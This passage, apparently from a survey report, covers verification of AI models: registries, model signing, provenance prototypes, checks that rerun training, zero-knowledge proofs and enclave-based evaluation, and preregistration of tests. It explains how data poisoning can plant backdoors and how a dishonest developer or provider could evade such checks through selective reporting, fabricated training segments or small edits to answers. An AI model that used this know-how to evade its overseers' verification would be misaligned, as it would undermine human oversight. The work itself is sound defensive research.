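| Refusal of unlogged items | Yes, customers must refuse by law | Yes, and software could also demand an inclusion proof |
| Readers able to spot a wrong entry | Government experts, from descriptions that developers write | The same experts |

A Merkle tree on the office's own servers would not be enough. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents a tool that keeps tamper-evident records of AI decisions, but describes it as a local evidence mechanism because it has no public service or witnesses. A registry office with the same setup could change the March score and rebuild its whole tree, and nobody outside would have an old root to compare with the new one.

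An inclusion proof shows that a model's registration is in the log, but not whether the office has since suspended it. A frontier registry might hold only a few thousand short entries, far fewer than a certificate log, so a customer's software could download them all and check for a suspension.

### Objections and the authors' replies

Compute thresholds become outdated. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight or nine months. At the faster rate, it falls to an eighth in two years. A model as capable as one that needed 10^26 operations in 2024 would then need about 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, and its developer would no longer have to register it on grounds of compute. McKernon and colleagues say governments must keep revising the thresholds and should switch to tests of ability when those tests improve.

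People who agree on revising the threshold may still disagree about whether to raise or lower it. It has to fall to keep covering models of the same ability. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes raising it so that the rules affect only a few of the most advanced systems. Hadfield's 2026 paper is closer to the second view, since it sets the threshold at the limit of the government's knowledge, whether or not models become dangerous there. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper would avoid thresholds for individual models by regulating large developers as companies.

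**Registration may come too late.** McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that a model could cause harm before release, for instance if someone stole it or its developers lost control of it during testing. They want governments to examine development eventually, but expect this to take much more staff and cooperation. Oversight before release has since become more important. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. They propose that developers disclose these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, either publicly or in private reports to regulators. The American policy group ARI (2026) wants the federal government to be informed about both the models used internally and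 the automation of research.

Customers can't enforce registration of a model that is never sold. The 2025 proposal for a rising threshold would instead rely on suppliers, by making access to the newest AI chips conditional on taking part in the scheme. Suppliers could then refuse chips to a developer outside the scheme before training, while the developer still needs them.

**The filings would attract thieves** because a single database would hold the secrets of every leading developer. McKernon and colleagues mention the 2015 breach of the US government's personnel office, which affected 22.1 million records. They propose collecting less, so developers would not file the locations of data centres or enough detail to copy a model. They also point to agencies that already guard secrets about nuclear and chemical plants. Commitments would add little to this risk, because a thief who copied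 the public log would get only digests.

Filing would take developers time, but they would mostly submit information they already have, and they would not have to run new tests or meet any safety standard. The authors rejected quarterly updates, which the US Commerce Department was then considering, as too frequent. Hadfield adds that a company building something so poorly understood ought to keep good records anyway. A drawback of the light burden is that a developer that runs fewer tests has fewer bad results to file.

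The government might misuse its position. McKernon and colleagues say the registry is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. They want the government to run it directly because outsourcing can create conflicts of interest, as when investors relied on credit-rating firms before the 2008 financial crisis. Direct government control addresses worries about private contractors, but not the suspicion that the office favours one developer. An off-switch gives anyone with that suspicion more to worry about.

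According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier developers in early August 2026 but declined to publish it. In late July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* described a possible regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. A registry run by such a body would be more independent of ministers but closer to the industry. Either the government or such a body could publish a log of registrations and suspensions without revealing the filings.

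*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes giving more governments access to confidential safety reports by having states exchange them through a platform that financial regulators already use. If several states kept copies and someone compared them, an official in one state would find it harder to change a report unnoticed.

### Registries for AI agents

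Newer proposals extend registration from models to agents (AI systems that act on someone's behalf), mainly so that people can find out whom to sue. Hadfield (2026) compares agents to corporations, which must register an address for receiving legal papers. As with models, anyone dealing with an agent would have to check its registration, which the government could revoke.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a version that participants designed at a workshop that August. A person or company would register an agent with a third-party registry and receive an identifier that works like a licence plate. Someone dealing with the agent could see that it had an owner without learning the owner's identity, and could ask the registry for more information if the transaction was risky. A neutral escrow would hold sensitive details and release them through legal process if the agent caused harm.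 In the cyberattack example, a similar escrow could keep the March filing and its random value in case the developer and the office both claimed to have lost them.

The workshop's scheme needs no new law or government body, but checking is optional, so it lacks the model registries' central requirement to refuse unregistered models. Hadfield had argued in the earlier paper that private registries can bind only their own members and that protecting third parties requires a public one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the scholar Werbach that would give deployers a different incentive to register. Basic registration would give an agent an identifier, while a fuller tier would record its function, its responsible deployer, its access to data and its degree of autonomy. Deployers who chose the fuller tier would gain legal protections, so they would have a reason to register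 even if customers never checked.

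## Prototypes that record how a model was built

The proposed registries would hold descriptions of models but no digests of their weights. Several prototypes start from such a digest, which lets anyone with a model file check that it is the one its maker produced. More ambitious designs also try to show that the model came from the data and code its maker names.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes several claims that a model's maker could sign. An integrity claim gives the model's digest. A provenance claim adds the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim covers anything else, such as a test score. A named person or organisation signs each claim, so anyone who finds it false knows whom to stop trusting. Some companies already sign integrity claims for the models they publish, but provenance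 claims still come mostly from research prototypes.

### Signing a model file

People usually download open models from a hub such as Hugging Face. The hub, or anyone who takes over a publisher's account there, could put a different file in the model's place. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues report in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) that researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, and that some account holders can change hundreds of models. They take Certificate Transparency as their precedent and adapt Sigstore, a system for signing open-source software. A developer signs a model like this:

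1. The developer logs in to an identity provider, such as Google or Microsoft, and receives a token that proves control of the account.
2. The developer's computer creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio returns a certificate that ties the key to the account and typically expires after ten minutes.
3. The signing software computes the model's digest and signs it with the private key, which the developer no longer needs afterwards.
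4. The software sends the digest, signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public transparency log, and receives an inclusion proof.
5. The developer publishes the signature, certificate and proof in a small bundle next to the model.

A model often consists of many files, including weights, settings and the table that splits text into tokens. The software can list the digest of each file in a manifest and sign the manifest. To speed up work on a very large file, it cuts the file into chunks *C*₁ to *C*ₙ, usually of one gigabyte each, and computes

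*H*(*H*(*C*₁) followed by *H*(*C*₂) … followed by *H*(*C*ₙ)),

where *H* is the digest function. Several processors can then work on different chunks at once.

To check the model, a user's computer recomputes the digests from the downloaded files and compares them with the signed ones. It then checks the signature, the inclusion proof and the account named in the certificate. The user has to know which account to expect, because an impostor can produce a valid signature from their own account.

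Computing digests takes nearly all the time needed to sign a model or check its signature. On a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory, Meiklejohn and colleagues signed the 30 GB of files for Llama-3.1-8B in 1.5 seconds. Llama-3.1-405B, at 2,276 GB, took 32 minutes because its files didn't fit in memory and the server had to read them from disk. The signature and the log entry added less than a second. Checking a signature takes about six milliseconds on top of the time needed to recompute the digests.

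Half an hour is acceptable when a company publishes a model, but it is a long wait every time a server loads one. CoSAI nevertheless recommends a check immediately before loading, because an insider could alter the file after an earlier check. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves the work to the graphics chip (GPU) that will run the model and computes the digests as the weights arrive. The paper reports speeds up to 269 times those of a conventional processor.

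The log matters most when someone steals a publisher's account and signs a doctored model. The signature is valid, so every user's check succeeds. But signing the model also creates an entry in Rekor under the publisher's name, and a publisher who monitors the log will see a signature it never made. Publishers have to keep checking for such entries, as domain owners do for certificates in Certificate Transparency logs.

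### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The company uses the OpenSSF Model Signing format, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer announced that June. The format works with either Sigstore's short-lived keys or a company's own long-term key, so a model can have a valid signature without a log entry.

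NVIDIA instructs users to check models against the company's own certificate, but not to consult a public log. If a thief signed a false model with NVIDIA's key, the model would pass this check, and there might be no public entry for NVIDIA to find. Users also download the certificate from the same catalogue service as the model, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace both.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's model hub, automatically signed each model on upload, using the uploader's identity, and recorded the signature in Sigstore's log. Kaggle then checked the signature itself and displayed a "signed" status. Publishers had nothing extra to do, but they had to trust Kaggle to sign only on their instructions. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore and labels the feature experimental. Hugging Face offers an older method,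 in which publishers sign their changes with keys they manage themselves. Studies from 2023 and 2024, which Meiklejohn and colleagues cite, found that fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used it.

None of these arrangements makes a user's software refuse an unsigned model. NVIDIA and IBM give users a command to run, and Kaggle's experiment showed them a label. CoSAI wants organisations to reject models without acceptable signatures, but each organisation would have to adopt and enforce its own policy. The closest equivalent to a browser would be the program that loads a model into memory, or a hub that accepted only signed uploads.

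Ordinary software has had the same difficulty. Maven Central, the main repository for Java packages, requires publishers to sign their packages. The Python Package Index made signatures optional and removed support for them in 2023, after few publishers used them and many of the signatures could not be verified. It has since adopted a replacement based on Sigstore. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* compares eight package systems and finds none that requires signatures from both the publisher and the registry and also enforces them in the user's software.

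Signatures on files also don't help customers of online services, because those customers never receive the files. They would depend instead on logs of the software the server runs.

### Compressed copies break the link

Even people who download a model often run a different file from the one its maker signed. Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that it fits on an ordinary computer. A third party usually does the conversion, which changes the file's digest. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that every such change requires new digests and signatures.

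A signature from the third party would show who converted the model, but a dishonest converter can sign a doctored file too. The reliable check is to repeat the conversion and compare digests. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked at the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for quantized files. Of the 198 they could assess, none recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion exactly. For up to 148 repositories, the original weights and any data used to tune the conversion were public, but there was no record of the environment in which the converter had built its software.

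Such details change the result because they affect rounding. Some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once, while others round after each. This small difference can change the scale that the software picks for a block of weights, and therefore the numbers it stores. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories. They reproduced seven bit for bit on a common type of processor once they had supplied the rounding setting and the exact precision of each part of the model. Fixing the rounding setting had no measurable effect on quality in their one test, so converters could make their files checkable with little loss of quality. Debian, a version of Linux, has already made more than 96% of its packages reproducible bit for bit.

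An exact rebuild exposes a dishonest converter but not a malicious original, which an honest converter would convert faithfully.

### Committing to the training data

A provenance claim has to cover the training data, which companies rarely want to publish. Meiklejohn and colleagues adapt a structure from encrypted messaging that lets a developer answer questions about individual items while keeping the rest secret. A keyed function assigns each item a position in a Merkle tree. Only the developer can compute the position, but anyone can check a proof that it is correct. To show whether the training data included a certain photograph, the developer proves which position the photograph would occupy and shows that the position holds it or is empty. The other positions contain commitments made with random values, so the proof does not expose their contents.

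In their test, committing to 100 million items took 96 seconds, and each answer took tens of microseconds. The answers apply only to exact copies, since a resized photograph has a different digest. A more serious weakness is that nothing links the commitment to the training, so a developer could commit to a clean dataset and train on another. Meiklejohn and colleagues leave that problem to other methods, including trusted execution environments.

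### Atlas: hardware-backed records of each stage

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype from Intel Labs built on those environments. The prototype produces one signed record for each operation in a model's development, such as cleaning a dataset, training on it or evaluating the result.

Suppose a company pays a cloud provider to clean a dataset and then train a model on it. The cleaning program runs inside a trusted execution environment based on Intel's TDX technology. Atlas's software computes the digest of every input and output, collects hardware-generated evidence of which software was running, and signs the whole record with a key generated inside the protected environment. When training starts, Atlas checks the cleaned dataset against this record and puts the record's digest into the record for the trained model. Someone who later receives the model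 can follow the digests back from stage to stage. If the provider swapped the dataset between cleaning and training, the new dataset's digest would not match the one in the cleaning record.

The records go into an extended version of Rekor. Atlas can also give each pipeline its own Merkle tree and include the root of one tree in the root of the next. Altering a record from an early stage would then change the root of every later tree, and a verifier could follow a model's history without searching one large log.

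Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning (training further) BERT language models and BGE reranker models, which sort search results. Atlas added less than 8% to training time, and the time to verify a model grew in proportion to its size. They call these results preliminary and plan fuller measurements.

Verifiers have to trust Intel's hardware, and the design does not cover physical attacks on it or attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. The design also assumes that the log operator is honest. Spoczynski and colleagues expect both model vendors and independent parties to run such logs. In the prototype, the same component both creates and verifies the records, which simplified the engineering.

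The most important gap for frontier models is in the hardware. TDX protects programs on Intel's general-purpose processors, but companies train large models on GPUs. Atlas protects data passing between the two, though Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that support for attesting GPUs is limited. The trial of Nvidia's enclaves by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute addresses this problem, but only for small systems.

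### AIBoMGen: a bill of materials from a restricted platform

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform, built at Ghent University and the research centre imec, that avoids the need for special hardware by training the model itself instead of leaving the developer in control. The platform issues a signed bill of materials, which lists what went into the model.

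The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings such as the number of passes through the data. The platform trains the model in an isolated container and computes digests of the inputs, the finished model and the training logs. It adds a description of the software environment and signs the result with its own key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature and compare the digests with the files. The developer can't run their own code on the platform because it might falsify the record.

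The test machine had one consumer graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 3060. The time to produce the bill of materials hardly depended on the length of the training run:

| Passes through the data | Training time | Time for the bill of materials | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.1 seconds | 0.39 seconds | 3.0% |
| 25 | 58.5 seconds | 0.39 seconds | 0.7% |
| 100 | 230.8 seconds | 0.38 seconds | 0.2% |

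The prototype also restricts developers, which is a larger drawback than anything these figures measure. It handles only standard classification and regression tasks in Google's TensorFlow software. A frontier developer writes its own training code, and would have to hand over that code, its data and its weights to whoever ran the platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a service, but describe their version as a proof of concept.

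Everyone who relies on the documents also has to trust the platform. It signs all of them with a single key, so anyone who stole that key could forge a bill of materials for any model. The platform has no public log where forgeries would show up, though its designers list Sigstore and Rekor as future work.

| Feature | Model signing with Sigstore | Atlas | AIBoMGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable append-only history | Yes, in Rekor | Yes, in an extended Rekor | No, signed documents in the platform's storage |
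| Independent operator | Yes, Sigstore runs the log | Possible, but model vendors may also run logs | No, the platform trains, signs and stores |
| Public reading | Yes | Open to verifiers, with access set by the operator | Only if the developer publishes the document |
| Defence against split views | None in the 2025 design | None, the operator is trusted | None |
| Refusal of unlogged items | No, checking is optional | Pipelines check their inputs | No, anyone can run a model without a document |
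| Readers able to spot a wrong entry | Publishers, for signatures in their own name | Verifiers who know the expected digests and stages | Verifiers can match files but not judge the data |

### Correct records of flawed models

Vandendriessche and colleagues say that their platform, AIBoMGen, will not detect poisoned data, meaning examples planted to corrupt the model. Such data can create a backdoor, which makes a model behave normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. AIBoMGen would compute the poisoned dataset's digest, train the model on it and sign an accurate bill of materials. Atlas would also miss poisoning that happened before its first record.

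If researchers later discover that a dataset was poisoned, they can use its digest to search the records for every model trained on it. CoSAI gives a similar example, in which auditors trace a model's bias back to its source.

A model can also be dangerous even if no one has tampered with it, and every signature and digest would still be correct. Finding the danger requires tests, which need their own records.

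### Rerunning samples of the training

If a developer refuses to train on someone else's platform and a verifier refuses to trust the developer's hardware, another approach is to log digests of the weights during training and later rerun small parts of it. In *Proof-of-Learning*, an early version of this idea, the trainer saves checkpoints (snapshots of the weights) and records the data used between them. In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a training transcript that would convince a verifier that a stated algorithm and dataset had produced a model. As Meiklejohn and colleagues point out, the verifier would need to see the entire dataset.

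*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) has a verifier rerun short segments of training, because over a short stretch the same starting weights and data lead to almost the same result. Repeating the whole run doesn't work as a check, since two honest runs from different random starting points end with different weights. After each pass through the data, the trainer puts the checkpoints into a Merkle tree and posts the root to a ledger. A random draw then selects some segments. The trainer hands over their checkpoints with inclusion proofs, and the verifier reruns the segments to see whether they end where the trainer said.

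If the trainer fabricated a share *s* of the segments and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is at least

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

If a tenth of the segments are fabricated, 20 random checks have about an 88% chance of finding at least one of them. If one in a hundred is fabricated, 20 checks have only an 18% chance, and the verifier needs about 300 to reach 95%. The verifier has to draw the segments after the trainer has made the commitment, because a trainer who knew which segments would be checked could do honest work only on those.

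*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a chain of digests from the training data to the final weights, but acknowledges that checking the chain shows only that the record is intact, not that the training was done correctly. Even checks that rerun the training have failed. Nguyen and colleagues cite work showing that attackers could forge Proof-of-Learning logs with less effort than honest training takes.

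SciCheck's own tests used models with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Each set of reruns took under 1.5 seconds, but the full procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mainly because the verifier also trains a reference model. *OVIG* (2026) uses a similar commitment for customers who pay a provider to train a model. The provider posts Merkle roots of its checkpoints, then opens the intervals that auditors select.

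In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) worked at the largest scale so far, with language models of 100 million to about 2 billion parameters. Saving full checkpoints at every update would be too slow, so their software multiplies the weights by a fixed, much smaller matrix and records a digest of the result. A cheat who changes only a few weights will almost certainly alter this digest. A cheat could change many weights without altering it, but random reruns are more likely to catch such a change. For the largest model, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The practical version depends on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's machine, and they assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate it.

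Their largest model has about one five-hundredth of the 10^12 active parameters that McKernon and colleagues suggested as a registration threshold. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact without revealing the data behind it, would remove the need to trust a program or show anyone the dataset. But Liu and Sharma consider existing proofs of whole training runs too slow, citing a system that takes up to a second per update for a model of only 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only that a committed checkpoint reaches a stated result on data the auditor chose, and does not cover the training steps.

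All these methods check only the runs a developer chooses to post. SciCheck lets researchers experiment off the ledger, since they rarely know the final design in advance. A developer could train ten models in private, pick the one with the best results, repeat its training on the ledger and pass every check.

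## Registering and proving evaluation results

A developer that releases a new model usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's results on safety tests. Suppose the card reports that the model gave harmful answers to 2% of dangerous questions. A reader might doubt the figure because the developer could have tested one model and released another, never run the test, or tested several versions and left out the worse results.

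Selective publication has already happened on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found one leading developer had tested 27 private versions of a model there and published only the top scorer. Even if all 27 versions were equally good, random error would make the top score about two standard errors too high on average.

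Zero-knowledge proofs and trusted execution environments can tie a score to a particular model and test, but they can't reveal results that a developer kept to itself, so some researchers want people to register tests before running them.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has weights with a certain digest and that those weights answer 460 of 500 test questions correctly. The reader would learn the digest and the score but not the weights.

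To make the proof, the developer's software breaks the calculation into small steps, writes an equation for each, and commits to the value at every step. Checking the equations one by one would expose the weights and take at least as long as running the model, so the software combines the equations into polynomials. A single false step produces a different polynomial, and two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. The verifier checks a random point from a range much larger than *d*, so a false calculation almost certainly fails. The software also mixes random numbers into the polynomials to hide the weights. In a zkSNARK, the kind of proof that most of these systems use, the software derives the point from a digest of the developer's commitments, so no verifier has to be present to choose it.

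South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied zero-knowledge proofs to whole benchmarks. Their software makes a proof for each test question and bundles the proofs with the digest of the weights. Anyone who has the correct answers can check the proofs and work out the score. A customer who later suspects that the provider has switched models can challenge the provider to prove that a particular answer came from weights with the same digest. The provider can answer customers immediately and make proofs only when challenged.

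The bundle contains the model's answer to every question, and a rival could train a copy on those answers. A further proof could hide the answers and reveal only the overall score, but then nobody could discover, for example, that a face-recognition system with a good score works badly for some groups.

The 2024 software was far too slow for commercial language models. It took 3.1 seconds to prove one result from an image classifier with 19,800 parameters, but 46 minutes to prove a single token from a language model with 250,000. At that rate, proving the results of a test with 500 one-token answers would have taken 16 days on one machine.

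Newer systems handle much larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured one called zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters, and *zkLLMPoT* went up to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, built with university researchers and StarkWare. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives its speed on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta.

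| System and model | Parameters | Time to make a proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 software, nanoGPT | 250,000 | 46 minutes for one token | 2.7 seconds |
| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes for one run | 2.4 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT, largest model | 13 billion | 2.2 minutes for 512 tokens, for the operations it covers | Not given |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, of which 17 billion are active for each token | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 17 seconds |

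*Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) describes a system that can prove a particular Llama model produced an answer. FlashProve runs on a single Nvidia H100 chip, after a 39-minute step that commits to the weights. At its measured speed, proving a benchmark of 1,000 questions with 1,024 tokens each would take about 2.6 hours and produce 19 gigabytes of proofs, which someone could check in less than five hours without a GPU. According to Constantin, just one other system had proved answers from this model before, and it needed 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens.

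A developer could easily do that for a benchmark it runs once. Proving every answer to every customer would be much harder, because FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Random challenges like those South and colleagues propose would take much less computation and would still give a provider a reason not to switch models.

The code may also contain mistakes. FlashProve's designers used the proof checker Lean to prove that their protocol is sound, but Pogorelec reports that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

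### The model in the proof and the model in use

FlashProve proves a slightly different calculation from the one a commercial service performs. Services use floating-point numbers and round at each step, while the proof uses whole numbers. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the two versions can diverge over a long answer, or when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. The provider then can't prove an answer that its model gave. A developer could still run a benchmark on the whole-number version and prove the score, but customers would be using the floating-point version, which is slightly different from the one tested.

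Song's alternative leaves the service's software unchanged and checks random samples of its floating-point work. If half of that work is false, the chance that 105 samples all miss it is one in 2^105. Someone who tried to cheat 2^64 times would still have less than a one in 2^40 chance of succeeding. The provider also commits to its hidden instructions and its rule for choosing words, which can both affect safety as much as the weights do.

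The guarantee does not cover a provider that falsifies slightly less than half the work. Lowering the threshold from half to a tenth raises the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and increases the proving work about 6.6 times. Song chose the default to catch providers that save money by using a cheaper model, and says the system does not protect against small changes to the output. In a safety test, changing a few words at the start of an answer could turn a harmful reply into a refusal. Song's method is therefore better suited to customers checking that they got the model they paid for than to regulators who suspect a faked safety score.

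Two other methods gain speed by not keeping the weights fully secret. The sampling method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes about 6 milliseconds to commit to a run and 12 to check it, but it reveals some of the weights to the verifier. *Sable* (2026) reproduces every rounding step exactly and proves results at least 40 times faster than zkLLM, partly because it ran on a newer chip, but it does not yet hide the weights. *Sable* would suit a model whose weights are already public, because readers could check the proof instead of rerunning the test.

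### Testing inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment avoids most of the extra calculation. The chip runs the model in the usual way and signs a statement of what it ran. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other:

1. A protected environment, or enclave, starts from published software and creates a key. The hardware signs a statement that the key belongs to that software.
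2. The developer checks the statement and sends the model's weights, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them. The auditor does the same with the test questions and the marking code.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result, with a signed statement that ties it to the digests of the model, the questions and the code.
4. The enclave publishes this statement in a transparency log.
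5. When the developer offers the model to customers, another enclave fetches the statement from the log. It refuses to run any model whose digest differs, and sends each answer with evidence linking it to the tested model.

The last two steps closely resemble Certificate Transparency, with the second enclave playing the role of the browser. The enclave automatically rejects an untested model, but this protection exists only if the provider uses such an enclave or customers require one.

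Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on an ordinary GPU, because Amazon's enclaves ran only on CPUs. They reported a 21.7-fold increase in cost, but that figure compares a CPU with a GPU, both without an enclave. At their prices of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, the enclave costs about 48 times as much.

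The enclave also had too little memory for the full model, so the test used a compressed version. It scored 51.4% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, while the full version scored 58.9% on the GPU. The procedure lets a developer deploy the full model after testing only the compressed copy, if an enclave made that copy. Customers could then receive a genuine certificate for a score that the model they are using would not have got.

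Enclaves on GPUs remove much of the delay. Trask and colleagues used one on a single H100 to test Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions from the safety benchmark AILuminate. They describe it as the first time an enclave has kept both a frontier-class company's weights and another organisation's test secret. The 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used GPT-2, an old and tiny model, and a test of five questions. Singapore's AI safety institute also used Trask and colleagues' system to test the Google model with its own private questions.

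Evaluators want to keep their questions secret because a model that has seen them in training can get an inflated score. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. Sending the questions through a developer's ordinary service reveals them to the developer, whose promise not to keep them is hard to check.

Both sides also had secrets in their code, so neither could read the other's full program to check that it wouldn't leak anything. The 2026 system lets each side black out parts of its code, provided those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Each side can then approve the other's program without reading all of it.

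The secrecy depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not colluding. In the pilot, Google both ran the cloud and owned the model, so the evaluators had to rely on the chip makers to keep their questions from Google. If the secret numbers built into the chips leaked, the protection would fail completely.

Trask and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 5% for running in this protected mode. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a larger overhead on the same type of machine. The two models tested produced 17.7% and 21.1% more tokens per second without the protection. Even so, hardware protection adds only a small fraction of the overhead that FlashProve does, and a company can use it now if the evaluator trusts the chip makers.

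### A test that the public can replay later

A proposal from 2026 would let the public check a system card's tests by running them again. Outsiders can't do that today, even if the evaluator's tools are open source, because they can't confirm which model the company tested or whether a published transcript is complete. The proposal has three parts:

1. The company includes a digest of the exact system in the name of every version it deploys, so that "Model 4.5" can't quietly become something else. It also makes the system deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output.
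2. The company runs the system card's tests inside a trusted execution environment, which records the complete transcripts, digests of the inputs and a signed statement of what ran.
3. The company places an identical copy of the system in escrow and commits to a date or condition for releasing it. One possible condition is that public models have become at least as capable in every dangerous field the tests cover.

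The weights would stay private until the release. In the meantime, the company could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the committed model produced selected answers. After the release, anyone with enough computing power could calculate the digest, rerun the tests and compare the answers with the transcripts.

The public would no longer have to trust an auditor indefinitely, but it might wait years for the check, and harm could occur before then. The risk of later exposure might still deter a company from faking a transcript. Someone would also have to decide when the release condition had been met, and a company could argue for a long time that its old model was still too dangerous to publish.

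Deterministic replay is technically awkward too, because of the rounding differences that Liu and Tsai encountered with compressed models. The proposal is still a concept, and carrying it out would require the company to preserve and eventually release the whole software environment along with the weights.

### Registering tests before running them

A complete transcript of one test run doesn't show whether there were other runs. Medicine has long had a similar problem with drug trials that companies ran and never published. Since 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has required researchers to register a trial publicly by the time they enrol the first patient. Its member journals won't publish an unregistered trial, which gives them some of the power that browsers have to enforce certificate logging.

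AI research has no such rule. *Reproducibility* (2025) recommends one, but acknowledges that publishers and reviewers would have to agree to it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting on evaluations, records whether a test's developers publicly registered its design beforehand, but failing to do so has no automatic consequence.

Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that registration makes sense for expensive experiments, but not for an AI experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion, because cheap experiments make it easy to keep trying until one gives the desired result. At that price and speed, a researcher could try 100 settings in 50 minutes for $100. If there is no real effect and each independent try has a 5% chance of appearing to show one, the chance of at least one false success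 is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%.

A more serious objection is that someone can run the experiment first and register it afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a way to prevent this. The researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, then filed a fixed plan on 25 March 2026 with the datasets, settings and rules for excluding answers. They later ran it on six models released after that date, so they couldn't have chosen the plan to suit the results.

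The method works less well for a developer testing its own model. The developer has working versions long before the public hears of them, so outsiders can't tell whether it filed its plan before or after trying them.

Researchers also change their plans for honest reasons. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) describes software that registers the rules of an evaluation before it starts and records later amendments. Its developers logged 147 amendments to their own study, kept every negative result, and stopped and redid four faulty runs. They could not have done this with a register that allowed no changes. Keeping the old version in the register lets readers judge each change.

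| Feature | *Attestable Audits* | Public-replay proposal | Plan filed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable append-only history | Yes, results go into a transparency log | Recordings meant to be unalterable, method left open | No, readers trust the registration site's dates |
| Independent operator | Left open | Left open | Yes, an outside site |
| Public reading | Results and digests | Everything, after the release date | Yes |
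| Defence against split views | None described | None described | None |
| Refusal of unlogged items | Yes, inside the customer-facing enclave | No | No |
| Readers able to spot a wrong entry | Anyone can check the evidence, but not whether the test is any good | Anyone able to rerun the model | Anyone can compare the plan with the results |

### Ten tests and nine results

A transparency log could hold a developer's test plans without exposing dangerous questions. Suppose that on 1 March a company adds ten entries to a log run by someone else. Each entry contains a commitment to a plan that specifies the test, the digest of its questions, the settings, the scoring rule and the number of attempts. The public part of each entry gives a 1 June deadline for publishing the result.

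By June the company has published nine results and opened the commitments to their plans. The tenth commitment is still unopened, and the company can't remove it from the log unnoticed.

The reader now knows that a result is missing, but not whether the model failed the test or the test broke down. The log's rules could require companies to publish a reason for every test they cancel. Otherwise, a company might register hundreds of tests, publish only the favourable results and claim it had abandoned the other tests.

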